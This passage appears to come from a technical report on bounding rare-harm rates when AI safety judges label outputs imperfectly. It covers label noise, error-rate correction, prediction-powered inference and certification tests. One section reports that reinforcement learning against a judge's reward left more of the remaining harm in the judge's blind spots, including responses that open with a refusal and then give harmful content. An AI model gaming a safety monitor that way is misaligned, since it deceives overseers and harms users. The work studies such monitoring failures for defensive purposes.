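P(J = 1 and V > t) ≥ P(H = 1 and V > t) for every such t.

If the draws are independent, the calibration data that set the threshold carry no information about the new output. The expected harm at the chosen threshold is then at most the expected flagged share, which is at most α. This condition is weaker than J ≥ H, which requires a flag on every harmful output. It is still demanding, because false alarms must make up for missed harms, and a judge probably raises few false alarms about the outputs a strict gate releases, which are the ones that look safest.

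### The claim that noisy labels are safe

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, conclude more optimistically that conformal methods usually remain valid when labels are wrong. They study prediction sets rather than gates. For a new example, conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Each label gets a score, which is higher when the label fits the example worse. The set includes every label whose score is at most the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score among the n calibration examples. If the calibration labels are noisy, the usual proof guarantees this probability only for the new example's noisy label.

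Let T be the score of the true label and T̃ the score of the noisy one. If P(T̃ ≤ t) ≤ P(T ≤ t) for every t, the set contains the true label at least as often as the noisy one, so the guarantee also holds for the true label. As with the gate condition above, this condition is on the two distributions, so the noise can still lower the score in individual cases.

Four propositions give settings where the comparison holds. Two concern classification, where noise replaces a fraction ε of labels with random draws from the K classes. The classifier only has to rank the classes in the right order for one common score, but for another it has to output the exact probabilities of the noisy labels, and ε must be at most (1 − 1/K)². The other two propositions concern numerical labels and noise that spreads them out without shifting their centre. In all four settings, a wrong label tends to fit the example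 badly and get a high score, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets.

Einbinder and colleagues' main real example is CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's labels for 2,000 images and tested against the majority vote on the other 8,000. The single labeller disagreed with the majority on about 5% of images. With a 90% target, coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the majority label) was 90% with clean calibration labels and about 93% with noisy ones, which also produced larger sets. They concluded that "a user should feel safe deploying conformal prediction even with noisy labels", apart from a few adversarial cases.

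Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, object that ignoring label noise makes the prediction sets needlessly large, especially with many classes. The exceptions are a more serious problem for a harm guarantee.

### Noise that makes harm look rarer

Einbinder and colleagues also simulated ten classes with 5% of the labels wrong. Random errors raised coverage above the 90% target, to about 94%, for an ideal classifier. Coverage fell below the target when they relabelled examples of the rarest class as the most common one. They note that such errors are not unusual in medicine, where an annotator is likely to label a rare abnormal case as normal. A judge makes the same kind of error when it labels rare harm as harmless.

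Coverage fell further, to between 85% and 87% depending on the score, when the wrong labels matched the classifier's own mistakes. Einbinder and colleagues consider such noise pathological and unlikely without a malicious attacker, but a judge that supplies the labels would produce much the same pattern if it missed the same harms as the scoring model.

Their fifth proposition, an impossibility result, shows that for any noise that changes how often each label occurs, some score gives lower coverage with noisy calibration labels than with clean ones. The proof assigns the lowest scores to the labels that the noise makes more common. With Judge B that label is "harmless", and a simple score can have this effect. Suppose a classifier gives every output a low score for "harmless" and a high score for "harmful", and α is 1.5%. Judge B labels 98.7% of outputs harmless, so with a large calibration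 set every prediction set contains only "harmless". These sets contain the true label 98% of the time, below the 98.5% target.

Later versions of the paper narrowed the claim to "dispersive" noise, meaning noise that increases variability. Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues (2022) put this restriction in their title, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise*, and Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) promise conservative results under such noise in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*. Both versions also cover conformal risk control. In one test, annotators wrongly added or left out about 1.75 objects per photograph, and calibration on 105 such photographs still kept the share of missed objects within its limit. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) points out that these results protect against only certain forms of random noise.

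For classification, the 2024 theorem requires the noise to move each example's label probabilities towards equality without changing their order. If the output itself determines whether it is harmful, the proxy must therefore flag each harmful output more than half the time. A reviewer who makes a random mistake on 5% of cases meets this requirement. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same output fails the requirement if it misses any harmful outputs, because it will never flag them, however many times it is run.

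### The correction for wrong labels

If the developer knows how much label error to expect, a stricter working level can allow for it. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true and noisy data, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. At any fixed threshold, the chance of covering the true label is then at most ε below the chance of covering the noisy one. The threshold comes from separate calibration data, so calibrating at a working level α′ gives

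P(set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α′ − ε.

For this to be at least 1 − α, the developer must use α′ = α − ε.

The 2022 paper by Einbinder and colleagues instead gives α′ = α + nε/(n + 1), and both later versions double the added term and keep the plus sign. The sign appears to be reversed. Perfect labels are a simple check because their distance from the truth is zero, which is below any ε. With α = 10% and ε = 5%, the 2022 formula gives a working level of almost 15%, so coverage with perfect labels and no tied scores would be about 85%, below the promised 90%. The corrected level is 5%. The paper's simulation also fits a minus sign, since the worst 5% noise lowered coverage from 90% to about 85%.

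The distance must also compare examples together with their harm labels. If it compares only the labels, it equals |r − θ|, which is zero for a judge that misses 500 harmful outputs and falsely flags 500 harmless ones. The distance between labeled examples is at most P(J ≠ H), the judge's overall error rate.

For a rare harm, this correction takes away much of the limit. Judge B is wrong on 0.9% of outputs, so a 2% limit becomes a working level of 1.1%. If a judge is wrong on 2% of outputs, the working level is zero, and a gate can pass only by withholding every output.

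When more is known about the noise, the correction can be less conservative. Penso and colleagues assume uniform noise at a known rate and subtract its expected contribution from the measured coverage. Their finite-sample margin is √(ln(4/δ)/2n) × (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), where ε is now the noise rate. With 10,000 labels, 5% noise and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.6 percentage points, which alone exceeds a 1% harm limit. They find the margin overly cautious in practice, but the guarantee depends on it. Their method extends to any known table of label confusions, provided the errors depend only on the true label. With two labels, that table consists of s and f, which a developer can estimate from trusted labels.

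### The direction of a real judge's errors

In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), Lee, Moon and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability p that a response is harmful, without an explanation. They trusted its verdict if p was below 0.07 or at least 0.93, and sent the remaining responses to a stronger judge. They chose the loosest cutoff at which the trusted verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration responses.

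They then used 1,609 human-labelled responses from WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, of which 267 were harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the harmful ones, or 11.2%, and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones. About 98% of its confident verdicts were correct, above the 95% requirement, but every confident error was a missed harm. Raising the cutoff to 0.99 reduced the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses but sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge, up from 19%. A newer version of Jev had 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms.

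Two open safety classifiers made similar errors when they also passed on their least confident 19%:

| Judge | Confident misses among 267 harmful responses | Confident false alarms | Confident misses shared with Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30 | 0 | |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 29 | 4 | 15 |
| WildGuard | 33 | 1 | 16 |

If their errors were independent, Jev and Llama-Guard-3 would have shared only about three misses. Some of the shared misses could be human labeling errors, since a response that several judges confidently pass may be harmless.

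In a separate human audit, two annotators labelled 200 responses from the end of two training runs that used Jev as the reward. They included 60 that Jev had confidently passed but another classifier, Qwen3Guard, had flagged. The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of the 60 (13.3%). Lee, Moon and colleagues conclude that treating classifier labels as the truth overstates Jev's confident misses seven- to ninefold.

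The human labels are also weak evidence. The two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They never both labelled the same confidently passed response as harmful, so a different rule for settling disagreements could have given a very different number of misses.

Jev confidently passed ten harmful responses under the rule used in the experiments. The stronger judge in those experiments, GPT-4o mini, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. Ten cases are too few to measure a catch rate, and one catch in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a more capable judge to find most of the harm that a cheap one confidently misses.

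### Training a model against the judge

Lee, Moon and colleagues also used judges as the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts the distribution of the model's outputs. They trained two chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the remaining harm with other classifiers. The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 for one run of Llama-3.1-8B under each of three rewards. The first two columns are percentages of all responses to harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard labeled the harm in the first two rows, and gpt-oss-120b labeled it in the third.

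| Reward | Harmful responses | Harmful and confidently passed | Share of harm confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.5% → 0.5% | 14% → 18% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.4% → 3.9% | 14% → 24% |
| WildGuard's probability | 9.8% → 3.0% | 1.0% → 2.0% | 10% → 66% |

When Jev's probability was the reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. The harm that Jev detected usually fell faster, so the harm it missed made up a larger share of the remaining harm.

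The 0-or-1 reward had a worse effect, and confidently passed harm rose significantly in both runs that used it. An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed this, since the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% in the same runs.

With WildGuard as the reward, harm that WildGuard confidently passed stayed roughly flat when measured by Qwen3Guard, but rose in both runs when measured by gpt-oss, significantly in one. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such late responses as unsafe, so it appears to miss the same kind of harm as WildGuard. However, no human checked these responses.

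If the classifiers' labels are roughly right, the last column shows that a judge's sensitivity can be far lower after training than before, which directly affects harm-rate bounds.

### Bounds from an assumed error rate

A developer without trusted labels can still bound θ by assuming a limit on the judge's errors. Suppose its sensitivity is at least s₀. The flagged outputs include at least a share s₀ of the harmful ones, so r ≥ s₀θ and

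θ ≤ r/s₀.

Judge B has r = 1.3%. Assuming only that it catches at least half of all harm (s₀ = 0.5) gives a bound of 2.6%, which is above the true harm rate of 2%. With a finite sample, the developer divides the upper bound on r by s₀. The earlier upper bound of about 1.5%, from a sample of 10,000 outputs, gives θ ≤ 3.0% with 95% confidence, provided that the judge does catch at least half of all harm.

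We cannot tell from the flag rate whether the assumed sensitivity of 50% is right. If Judge B's sensitivity were 30%, it would flag 0.7% of outputs, and dividing by 0.5 would give 1.4%, well below the true harm rate.

A benchmark result is not enough to justify a value of s₀ either. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses in WildGuardTest. If the developer counted every response that Jev did not confidently pass as flagged, this would support s₀ = 85% at 95% confidence, but only for harmful responses like those in the benchmark. Among the responses that gpt-oss labeled harmful in the WildGuard training run, the share that the judge did not confidently pass fell from 90% to 34%, so even s₀ = 50% would have been too high by the end.

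A limit on the judge's overall error rate gives another bound. If P(J ≠ H) ≤ e, the missed harms make up at most a share e of all outputs, so

θ ≤ r + e.

The bound is 2.2% with Judge B's true error rate of 0.9%. It is 9.8% with Judge A's 4.1%, because e includes false alarms and the bound is calculated as if all of them might be misses.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, show how small a certified e can be at present. They fine-tune existing safety classifiers on labelled responses and compress the changes into a short string of bits. A PAC-Bayes bound then adds to the judge's training error a penalty for the string's length. A short string cannot store many labels, so a judge with a short string and a low training error should also do well on new data.

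Lamb and colleagues tested five classifiers on four benchmarks, with between 792 and 300,567 labelled examples. On the largest, BeaverTails, their best method gave upper bounds on the error rate of 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the classifier, with 95% confidence. Ordinary fine-tuning produced strings of 0.8 to 28 million bits and an upper bound of 100%, which is useless. Even with e = 16.9%, a developer whose model was never flagged could claim only that its harm rate was at most 17%.

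A larger sample would hardly improve this. Their shortest strings, for one classifier, are 80 bits long. With that length and 300,567 examples, their formula adds less than one percentage point to an error rate near 17%, so almost all of e would be actual disagreement between the judge and the labels.

The certificate also requires labelled examples from the population on which the judge will be used, so a new model, system prompt or mix of users requires a new certificate. A developer with that many trusted labels for a model's outputs could skip the judge and bound θ directly. If θ were 2%, 300,567 labels would give an upper bound of about 2.04%. The certificates may be useful for comparing judges or deciding whether to deploy one, but bounding a rare harm still requires trusted labels.

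### Several judges with the same blind spot

With three or more judges, a developer can try to infer their error rates from how often they agree, a method called latent-class analysis. Three judges produce eight possible patterns of flags, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. If the judges err independently given H, there are also seven unknowns: θ and each judge's s and f. The developer can then solve for all seven without any trusted labels, provided each judge is better than chance.

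Shared misses make the estimated harm rate wrong, and the developer cannot detect the error from the flags. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and 500 of these look harmless to every judge, so the judges flag them no more often than harmless outputs. Each judge catches 80% of the other 1,500 independently. The pattern of flags is then exactly what the developer would see if only 1,500 outputs were harmful and each judge had a sensitivity of 80%. The estimate would be θ = 1.5%, when the true harm rate is 2% and the true sensitivity is about 60%. The statistical model would fit perfectly, and adding more judges that miss the same 500 outputs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

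The WildGuardTest results allow a rough check with two judges. A harmful response counts as caught if the judge did not confidently pass it. Jev caught 237 of the 267 harmful responses and Llama-Guard-3 caught 238, with 223 caught by both. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, assuming that the rounds are independent. The same method gives an estimate of 237 × 238/223, or about 253 harmful responses. At least one judge caught 252, so the estimate implies that both missed about one, when they actually both missed 15.

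Judges from different companies can share misses because they learned from similar data or because some harm is hard for any of them to recognise. If the developer assumes that at most a share c of harmful outputs lies in this common blind spot, dividing the estimated θ by 1 − c corrects for it. In the example, c = 25% raises the estimate from 1.5% to the true 2%, but the developer cannot estimate c from the judges' flags. Careful reviewers would have to check outputs that every judge passed. About 0.5% of these are harmful in the example, so the reviewers would need to label about 580, drawn at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful output.

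## Correcting a judge with a small set of trusted labels

Reviewers can measure a judge's errors by labelling some of the same outputs. Suppose they label m outputs drawn at random and find m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless. The judge labels those m outputs and a much larger random sample of N others. The trusted labels alone give a valid upper bound on θ, so adding the judge is worthwhile only if it lowers that bound. When the harm is rare, adding the judge can easily raise the bound.

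In the main example, the model has θ = 2% and reviewers find 20 harmful outputs among 1,000. Judge A (s = 0.9, f = 0.04) flags 18 of those 20 and 39 of the 980 harmless ones. It also flags 5.72% of another million outputs.

### Inverting the error rates

Solving r = f + (s − f)θ for θ gives

θ = (r − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The developer takes r from the large sample and estimates s and f from the trusted labels. For Judge A, the result is (5.72% − 3.98%)/(90% − 3.98%), or 2.0%.

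The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. The number of false alarms among 980 harmless outputs typically varies by about six either way. The estimate would be 2.7% with 33 false alarms instead of 39, and 1.3% with 45.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the large-sample variance of this estimate. When N is very large, it is

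[(1 − θ)f(1 − f) + θs(1 − s)] / [m(s − f)²].

An estimate from the trusted labels alone has variance θ(1 − θ)/m. For Judge A, the estimate that combines them with unlimited judge labels has 2.7 times that variance, so with 1,000 trusted labels it is about as precise as an estimate from 370 trusted labels alone.

Dividing by s − f also magnifies any mistake in the error rates, as Fiedler (2026) stresses in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Such mistakes can arise when developers save labels by reusing error rates measured on another model. Suppose Judge A's false-alarm rate is 4% on an old model but 3% on a new one, whose harm rate θ is 2%. The judge flags 4.74% of the new model's outputs, and correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimate of 0.86% instead of 2%.

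Fiedler found a large difference of this kind on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. For one judge, s − f was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In his tests, using the same error rates for two models could make the better model appear worse with high confidence.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating s and f separately. It starts from the flag rate r̂ in the large sample and subtracts the judge's average error on the trusted examples:

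θ̂ = r̂ − (1/m) Σ (Jᵢ − Hᵢ).

Among the 1,000 trusted examples, Judge A flags 57 and reviewers find 20 harmful, so the judge's average error is 3.7 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 5.72% − 3.7%, or 2.0%. This estimate is unbiased at any sample size and for any judge, because the judge's expected error is the same in both random samples.

Prediction-powered inference is unbiased, but here it is less precise than using the trusted labels alone. With trusted labels alone, the uncertainty comes from the number of harmful outputs in the sample, which has a standard deviation of 4.4. With prediction-powered inference, it comes from the judge's net error, the number of false alarms minus the number of misses, which has a standard deviation of 6.3. The variance is therefore 2.0 times as large. Judge A raises about 39 false alarms in the sample, and their count varies more than the count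 of 20 harmful outputs.

The tuned version gives the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = H̄ + λ(r̂ − J̄),

where H̄ and J̄ are the harmful and flagged shares of the trusted sample. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the plain version. If the trusted sample happens to contain more flagged outputs than usual, it probably also contains more harmful ones, so the formula lowers the estimate. With unlimited judge labels, the best weight is

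λ* = Cov(H, J)/Var(J) = P(H = 1 | J = 1) − P(H = 1 | J = 0).

For Judge A this is about 0.31, because 31% of its flags are correct and 0.2% of the outputs it passes are harmful. Chen and colleagues show that for 0/1 labels, the tuned version is equivalent in large samples to a weighted average. The developer measures the harm rate separately among flagged and unflagged trusted examples, then weights each rate by that group's share of the large sample. In the example this gives 5.72% × 18/57 + 94.28% × 2/943, or 2.0%.

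| Variance relative to trusted labels alone | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate inversion | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| Tuned, with the best weight | 0.73 | 0.45 |

Judge B (s = 0.6, f = 0.001) is the more useful of the two judges once trusted labels are used to correct it, although it was the more dangerous one uncorrected. The plain version beats trusted labels alone exactly when λ* is above one half. For a rare harm, this roughly requires more than half of the judge's flags to be correct, and 92% of Judge B's flags are.

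Error-rate inversion needs a better judge. When harm is rare, inversion improves on trusted labels alone only if the judge's false-alarm rate f is below about θs(2s − 1), where θ is the harm rate and s is the judge's sensitivity. At θ = 2% and s = 0.9, f would have to be below about 1.4%.

### The price of tuning

In practice the developer has to estimate λ* from the same scarce trusted labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the original claim for the tuned version, that it always improves on intervals from labelled data alone, holds only in large samples. If the judge's labels are pure noise, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight is almost never exactly zero, and any other weight adds variance.

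Mani and colleagues analyse a cross-fitted version, which splits the trusted labels in half, uses each half to set the weight for the other, and averages the two results. This keeps the estimate unbiased. For normally distributed data, they find that it beats trusted labels alone only if the correlation between judge and truth is above 1/√(m/2 − 2). Judge A's correlation of 0.52 would exceed this threshold with as few as 12 trusted labels.

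Rare harm is far from normally distributed, but the paper also gives an exact formula that holds for any distribution. With unlimited judge labels, the formula implies that Judge A helps only with at least about 140 trusted labels. At 1,000 trusted labels, the relative variance is 0.77, close to the ideal 0.73. If the model's harm rate is 0.2% instead of 2%, the break-even point rises to about 1,160 trusted labels.

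When all the trusted labels are used both to choose λ and to compute the estimate, the usual standard error still treats λ as fixed. The reported interval is therefore always narrower than the one from trusted labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein-structure data with a correlation of 0.81. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from cross-fitting or from trusted labels alone.

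### Noisy hypothesis testing

Feng and colleagues use a three-step noisy hypothesis test that converts a limit α on the harm rate into a limit on the flag rate, r_α = f + (s − f)α.

1. Estimate s and f from the trusted labels, and compute r̂_α.
2. Subtract a margin for sampling error. At the 5% level, the critical flag rate is

   c = r̂_α − 1.645 × √[r̂_α(1 − r̂_α)/N + α²ŝ(1 − ŝ)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f̂(1 − f̂)/m₀].

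3. Certify the model if its flag rate in the large sample is below c.

The terms under the square root are the variances from estimating r, s and f. More judge labels shrink only the r term.

Suppose the limit is α = 3%, so the model with θ = 2% should pass. Judge A's estimates give r̂_α = 6.56% and a margin of 1.05 points, so c is 5.51%. The judge flags 5.72% of outputs, which is above c, so the developer does not certify the model. The trusted labels alone give an exact upper bound of 2.9%, which is below α, so the model passes that test. Over repeated samples, the model passes the noisy test roughly 40% of the time and the exact test on trusted labels 56% of the time.

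Feng and colleagues derive a rule for when the judge increases power in large samples:

(s − f)² > [α²s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

In this example both judges fail the test. For Judge A the left side is 0.74 and the right side is 2.1, mostly because of false alarms. For Judge B the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.60. Judge B raises hardly any false alarms, but 20 harmful outputs are too few to measure its sensitivity well, and the test multiplies that uncertainty by the limit α, which is larger than θ. The test also depends on θ, so a developer has to try a range of plausible values.

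Feng and colleagues used Llama models to judge two small toxicity classifiers on the Jigsaw and Hate Speech datasets, and a 7-billion-parameter chat model on SafeRLHF. The false certification rate stayed near the intended 5%. The noisy test had much more power than a test using human labels alone when the judge was good, and less when the judge was poor. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power than the noisy test. All of these tests had less power than an ideal test that uses the exact values of s and f. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap.

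The abstract claims finite-sample control of false certification, but the theorem is weaker. It bounds the probability of false certification by the chosen level plus a remainder of order 1/√N + 1/√m₁ + 1/√m₀. With 20 harmful examples, 1/√m₁ is 0.22, and the theorem gives no constant that would make the remainder small compared with 5%. Feng and colleagues also list rare failures among the cases where their normal approximation may be inaccurate.

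Suppose a model's harm rate is exactly at the limit of 1%, the developer has 300 trusted labels, and Judge B labels a huge sample. In 25% of trusted samples, there is at least one harmful output and Judge B happens to catch every one. The test then estimates Judge B's sensitivity as 100%, with a variance of zero. Judge B's flag rate of 0.7% falls below the critical value, so the developer certifies the model. The false-certification rate is therefore at least 25%, five times the stated level.

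### Exact bounds from both kinds of label

Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial bounds as a future remedy, and a developer can build one directly from the identity. The formula (r − f)/(s − f) rises with r and falls as s or f rises. A safe upper bound on θ therefore needs an upper bound r⁺ on the flag rate and lower bounds s⁻ and f⁻ on the error rates:

θ ≤ (r⁺ − f⁻)/(s⁻ − f⁻), provided r⁺ < s⁻.

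Each part has an exact Clopper–Pearson bound. Given the number of harmful trusted examples, the number the judge catches is binomial, and the same is true of false alarms among the harmless ones. If each bound has error level δ/3, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ by a union bound, which doesn't require the three errors to be independent.

For Judge A and a total δ of 5%, r is at most 5.77%, s is at least 66.4% and f is at least 2.76%. These limits give θ ≤ 4.7%, compared with 2.9% from the trusted labels alone. The bound is valid, but adding a million judge labels has made it much looser. Even if the developer knew r exactly and split the 5% between the limits on s and f, the bound would be 4.4%.

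Part of the loss comes from assuming the worst about s and f at the same time. The bound would be 2.8% if the developer knew f exactly, and 3.4% if it knew s exactly. The two estimates are unlikely to both be badly wrong in the unsafe direction, but a union bound can't account for that.

Two other decompositions sometimes do better. The developer can put exact upper bounds on the harm rate among flagged outputs and among unflagged ones, then combine them using r⁺. Or it can add the flag rate to the share of outputs that are missed harms, since every harmful output is either flagged or missed:

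θ ≤ P(J = 1) + P(H = 1 and J = 0).

*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) uses this second approach for 0/1 losses and recommends giving most of δ to the part that relies on trusted labels. The table splits δ into 0.5% for the flag rate and 4.5% for the misses, and into equal thirds for each of the other two methods.

| 95% upper bound on θ | Judge A | Judge B |
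|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trusted labels alone | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Bounds on r, s and f | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Bounds on r and on harm among flagged and unflagged outputs | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Flag rate plus missed harm | 6.4% | 2.8% |

Only one combination gives a lower bound than the trusted labels alone, by about a tenth of a percentage point. The developer has to choose the method before seeing the data, because picking the smallest of four bounds afterwards would break the 95% guarantee. With this many trusted labels and a harm this rare, the simplest exact bound is probably the best choice.

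### A limit on the labels a judge can save

A cleverer estimator can't save many more labels unless the judge improves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The judge therefore multiplies the effective number of trusted labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²),

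where ρ is the correlation between H and J. They also proved that this factor is at most two if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

For a harm rate, the model succeeds when an output is harmless, so its score is 1 − θ. The condition on agreement then means that the judge's overall error rate, f(1 − θ) + (1 − s)θ, is at least θ. This simplifies to f(1 − θ) ≥ sθ, which means that at most half of the judge's flags are correct.

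The factor of two follows from this. Since ρ² = λ*(s − f), and λ* is at most the share of flags that are correct, ρ² can't exceed that share. Judge A is correct on 95.9% of outputs, less than the model's score of 98%, so the limit applies, and its factor is 1.37. Judge B is correct on 99.1%, so the limit does not apply, and its factor is 2.2.

By the same formula, ρ² also can't exceed the judge's sensitivity. To make each trusted label worth ten, a judge would need to be correct in more than 90% of its flags and catch more than 90% of the harm. That requires a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.2% or less at θ = 2%, and roughly 0.02% or less at θ = 0.2%. A given judge helps less when the model is safer, and at θ = 0.2% Judge A's factor is only 1.04.

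A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any of this. If a judge flagged a random 2% of outputs from a model with θ = 2%, it would agree with the truth 96% of the time, and its flag rate would match the harm rate. But its flags would contain no information about which outputs were harmful, so they wouldn't reduce the number of trusted labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues estimated the best possible factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two, except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped somewhat. Judges have become much better since these 2024 models, but the condition depends on how good the judge is relative to the model it evaluates, and the evaluated models have improved too.

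The theorem also assumes that the developer draws the outputs for review at random and treats all outputs alike. A developer can do better by choosing which outputs to label, or by using a judge whose task is much easier than the model's.

### Which correction to report

Lee and colleagues recommend error-rate inversion, while Chen and colleagues recommend tuned prediction-powered inference or its equivalents. Chen and colleagues have the stronger case on precision, because they prove that in large samples inversion has a higher variance than even plain prediction-powered inference, unless the judge is perfect.

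One study compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using reviewers' labels for a random 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons. The tuned version's 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. Intervals from inversion were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they gave almost no information. In some cases, intervals around the uncorrected judge's estimate never contained the true win rate.

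Lee and colleagues accept the higher variance because inversion can remain unbiased when the mix of harmful and harmless outputs changes. To reduce the variance, they run a small pilot and then choose how many examples of each true label to collect. Collecting a chosen number of harmful examples is hard when the harm is rare, because nobody knows which outputs are harmful until someone reviews them.

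Their interval also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when it estimates each error rate. A judge that catches three out of three harms therefore gets an estimated sensitivity of 80% instead of 100%, which avoids the zero variance in the noisy test. The interval still relies on a large-sample approximation. Chen and colleagues' simulations used true rates between 10% and 90%, and the win rates in their real data were close to 50%, so good coverage there is weak evidence of good coverage at a harm rate of 1%.

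*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different compromise, which estimates θ, s and f together by maximum likelihood while restricting s and f to plausible ranges. By default, these ranges are 75% Bayesian intervals computed from the trusted labels. Without the constraints, the method matches the tuned version in large samples. On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version with separate error rates for the judge's more and less confident labels lowered it by up to about 30%.

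This estimator is biased, so Dorner and colleagues' theorem does not limit it, but the bias also makes it unsuitable for a guarantee. Shen and colleagues show that if the developer fixes s and f at wrong values, the error in the estimate of θ persists however much data arrives, and that for a rare harm a mistake in f matters most. If the developer fixed Judge A's false-alarm rate at 4.5% instead of 4%, the estimate would approach 1.4% as the judge-labelled sample grew, although the true harm rate is 2%.

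Shen and colleagues' theory doesn't cover the method they use in practice, which has ranges instead of fixed values. That method also uses the trusted labels twice, once to set the ranges and again to fit the model. Mean squared error is a reasonable target for someone tracking progress between model versions, but it penalises overstating harm as much as understating it. A developer making a safety claim mainly needs to avoid understating harm.

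### Calibrating a gate with both kinds of label

The same corrections can help set a gate's threshold. As before, the true loss counts outputs that are harmful and released, and the proxy loss counts outputs that are flagged and released. Einbinder and colleagues start at the strictest threshold and loosen it as usual, but compute the upper bound on the true risk from both the trusted and the proxy labels.

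For general losses, the method pairs each trusted example with its own block of unlabelled ones. It takes the average proxy loss in the block, adds the true loss of the trusted example and subtracts its proxy loss. With m trusted examples, this gives m independent numbers whose expected value is the true risk, so a finite-sample bound applies to them directly, without splitting the failure probability δ between separate bounds. The judge's weight λ has to stay at 1, because tuning it on the same labels would break the guarantee. Choosing a better weight requires additional labelled data.

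For 0/1 losses, the method bounds the share of outputs that are harmful and released by adding two exact bounds. One is on the share that are flagged by the judge and released, and the other is on the share that are harmful, missed by the judge and released. Suppose the limit is 2% at 95% confidence and there are 500 trusted labels. Those labels alone allow at most four harmful releases, so a threshold that releases six fails. But if the judge flagged all six, and 1.3% of a million unlabelled outputs are both flagged and released, the threshold passes because the combined bound is about 1.9%, which is 1.3% plus 0.6% for possible misses.

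Einbinder and colleagues tested these methods on ImageNet, where prediction sets had to contain the true label at least 85% of the time, with 90% confidence. The proxy labels came from a classifier that was about 81% accurate. The exact 0/1 method did best with few trusted labels, and the general method did better with a few thousand. A version based on the normal approximation was less cautious, but with 130 trusted labels it missed the target in 18% of splits, more than the permitted 10%. Treating the classifier's labels as true made the sets too small.

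If the judge is the gate, its labels don't tighten the bound, because the proxy loss is always zero and all the information about missed harm comes from the trusted labels. With two missed harms in 1,000, the bound is about 0.63% without the judge's labels and slightly higher with them, because the 0/1 method still allocates part of δ to the proxy loss. To get a tighter bound from a judge's labels, the developer needs a second judge that catches some of the harm the first one misses.

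### When the trusted labels are disputed

The trusted labels can be wrong too, because reviewers make mistakes and disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers agree or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements. Feng and colleagues leave disputed labels to future work and warn that bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate.

Reviewers' mistakes can still bias the corrected estimate. If reviewers flag a share s_h of truly harmful outputs and a share f_h of harmless ones, each of the unbiased methods above estimates f_h + (s_h − f_h)θ instead of the true harm rate θ. For example, if reviewers miss a quarter of the harmful outputs and flag no harmless ones, these methods will on average estimate a harm rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 2%.

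When two people review the same output and disagree, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For OpenAI's clinicians, this gives a lower bound of 11.5% to 14.5% if each case had a correct answer, whether or not their errors were independent. Agreement gives no upper bound on errors, because both reviewers can miss the same harm.

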